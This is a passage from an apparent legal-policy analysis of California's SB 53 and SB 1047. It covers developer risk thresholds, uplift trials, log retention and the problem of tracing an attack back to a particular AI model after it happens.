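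This gap matters legally because Anthropic uses the same thresholds in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. The act lets large developers define their own thresholds, so a demanding one is probably not a violation in itself. But a developer's threshold doesn't change the statutory definition, and after an attack the company might have to report a contribution that fell short of its own threshold. The practical gap is smaller, since Anthropic applied extra restrictions on sensitive biology to Mythos 5.1 even though it had decided the model did not meet the stricter threshold.

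A strict threshold also needs good tests. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers objected that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for this threshold since at least late May. They estimated that human participants in one existing test had two to ten times the model's resources. If they are right, Anthropic may have underestimated what the model can do.

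OpenAI's top threshold for cybersecurity measures what a model can do by itself, not how much it helps an attacker. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level, called Critical. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal. This threshold fits SB 53's item on unsupervised cyberattacks fairly well, but it is much harder to meet than "materially contribute". A model that could break into poorly defended hospitals by itself might not qualify, although it could still contribute to a catastrophe.

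Google's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks, which required a tenfold saving in cost or resources, was also stricter than the statute. The Amazon researchers' test is stricter too. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who began with the model and for people who revised an earlier plan. For example, the model improved the practical side of existing chemical plans, but the researchers did not count this as material uplift. A company has good reason to require statistical significance before it announces a finding, but a small trial can miss an important effect, and nothing in SB 53 makes a contribution immaterial because a trial was too small to detect it.

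### Evidence after an attack

A trial estimates a model's average effect. After the attack at the railway station, the state would have to show what the chatbot did for one man, and the facts about him could outweigh the average. In the worked example, where 4% of people succeed without the chatbot and 5% succeed with it, 20% of the successes with the chatbot depend on it. But many of the people who would have succeeded anyway probably never got stuck. The man had failed more than once before he asked for help, and among people like him, the share of successes that depend on the chatbot could be well over half.

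The developer's logs could show what he asked, when he asked it and what the chatbot answered, but investigators would also need his notebook, purchases and search history to tell whether he followed the advice. If the notebook records a new temperature the morning after the conversation, and a working batch that week, the chatbot's role looks important. If he had written down the same temperature before the conversation, the chatbot only confirmed it. Logs can also help the developer, and OpenAI has relied on a full chat history in its defence in *Raine*.

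Investigators could also put the man's questions to the same version of the chatbot, to its rivals and to a search engine. They would have to repeat each question many times, because a model's answers vary. If every rival gives the same correction, that weakens the case for but-for cause, though it doesn't show that the man would have asked a rival. This test is possible only if the developer has kept the old version with its filters and settings.

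SB 1047 would have preserved some of this evidence. The California Legislature's enrolled text would have required developers to keep their safety test results for as long as a model was available and for five years afterwards, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 53 requires less: in AGORA's copy, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but the act does not require it to keep users' conversations.

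Developers may not keep conversations for long. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. If a developer deleted everything after 30 days, and the man released his toxin three months after fixing his batches, the most important conversation would be gone unless a safety filter had flagged it. The developer might then have trouble deciding whether it had an incident to report.

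If the man had run a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer would have had no logs. SB 1047, which never became law, would have required developers to make harms traceable to their models, including in cases like this. The duty covered derivatives as well as the original model, but only "to the extent reasonably possible". That might have required little of a company that published its model's weights, since users could remove most identifying marks.

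The duty suits an AI agent better than a chatbot that gives advice. An agent's commands leave traces in the systems it enters, and a developer could design the agent to make those traces recognisable. A chatbot's advice about a failed batch may leave no trace outside the conversation. Even perfect attribution would only identify the model involved, so the state would still have to show how much the model contributed.

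SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to keep records, including identities and internet addresses, of customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Those records might have identified a hostile group that retrained a stolen model on a very large scale, but they would not have helped identify a criminal who retrained one with little computing power.

SB 53 has no duty of attribution. Its incident reports need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could meet these requirements in a paragraph without attaching logs, which the attorney general would have to obtain separately.

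Attacks that involve several agents would be harder to reconstruct. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use the progress a different model had already made against the same target, and they warn that this could complicate attribution. Suppose one company's agent opens a way into a water utility, and a month later a criminal uses another company's agent to get in the same way and shut off the pumps. The second company's logs would show a quick, easy attack, and its agent would look more capable than it was. The first company might never learn that its agent had contributed.
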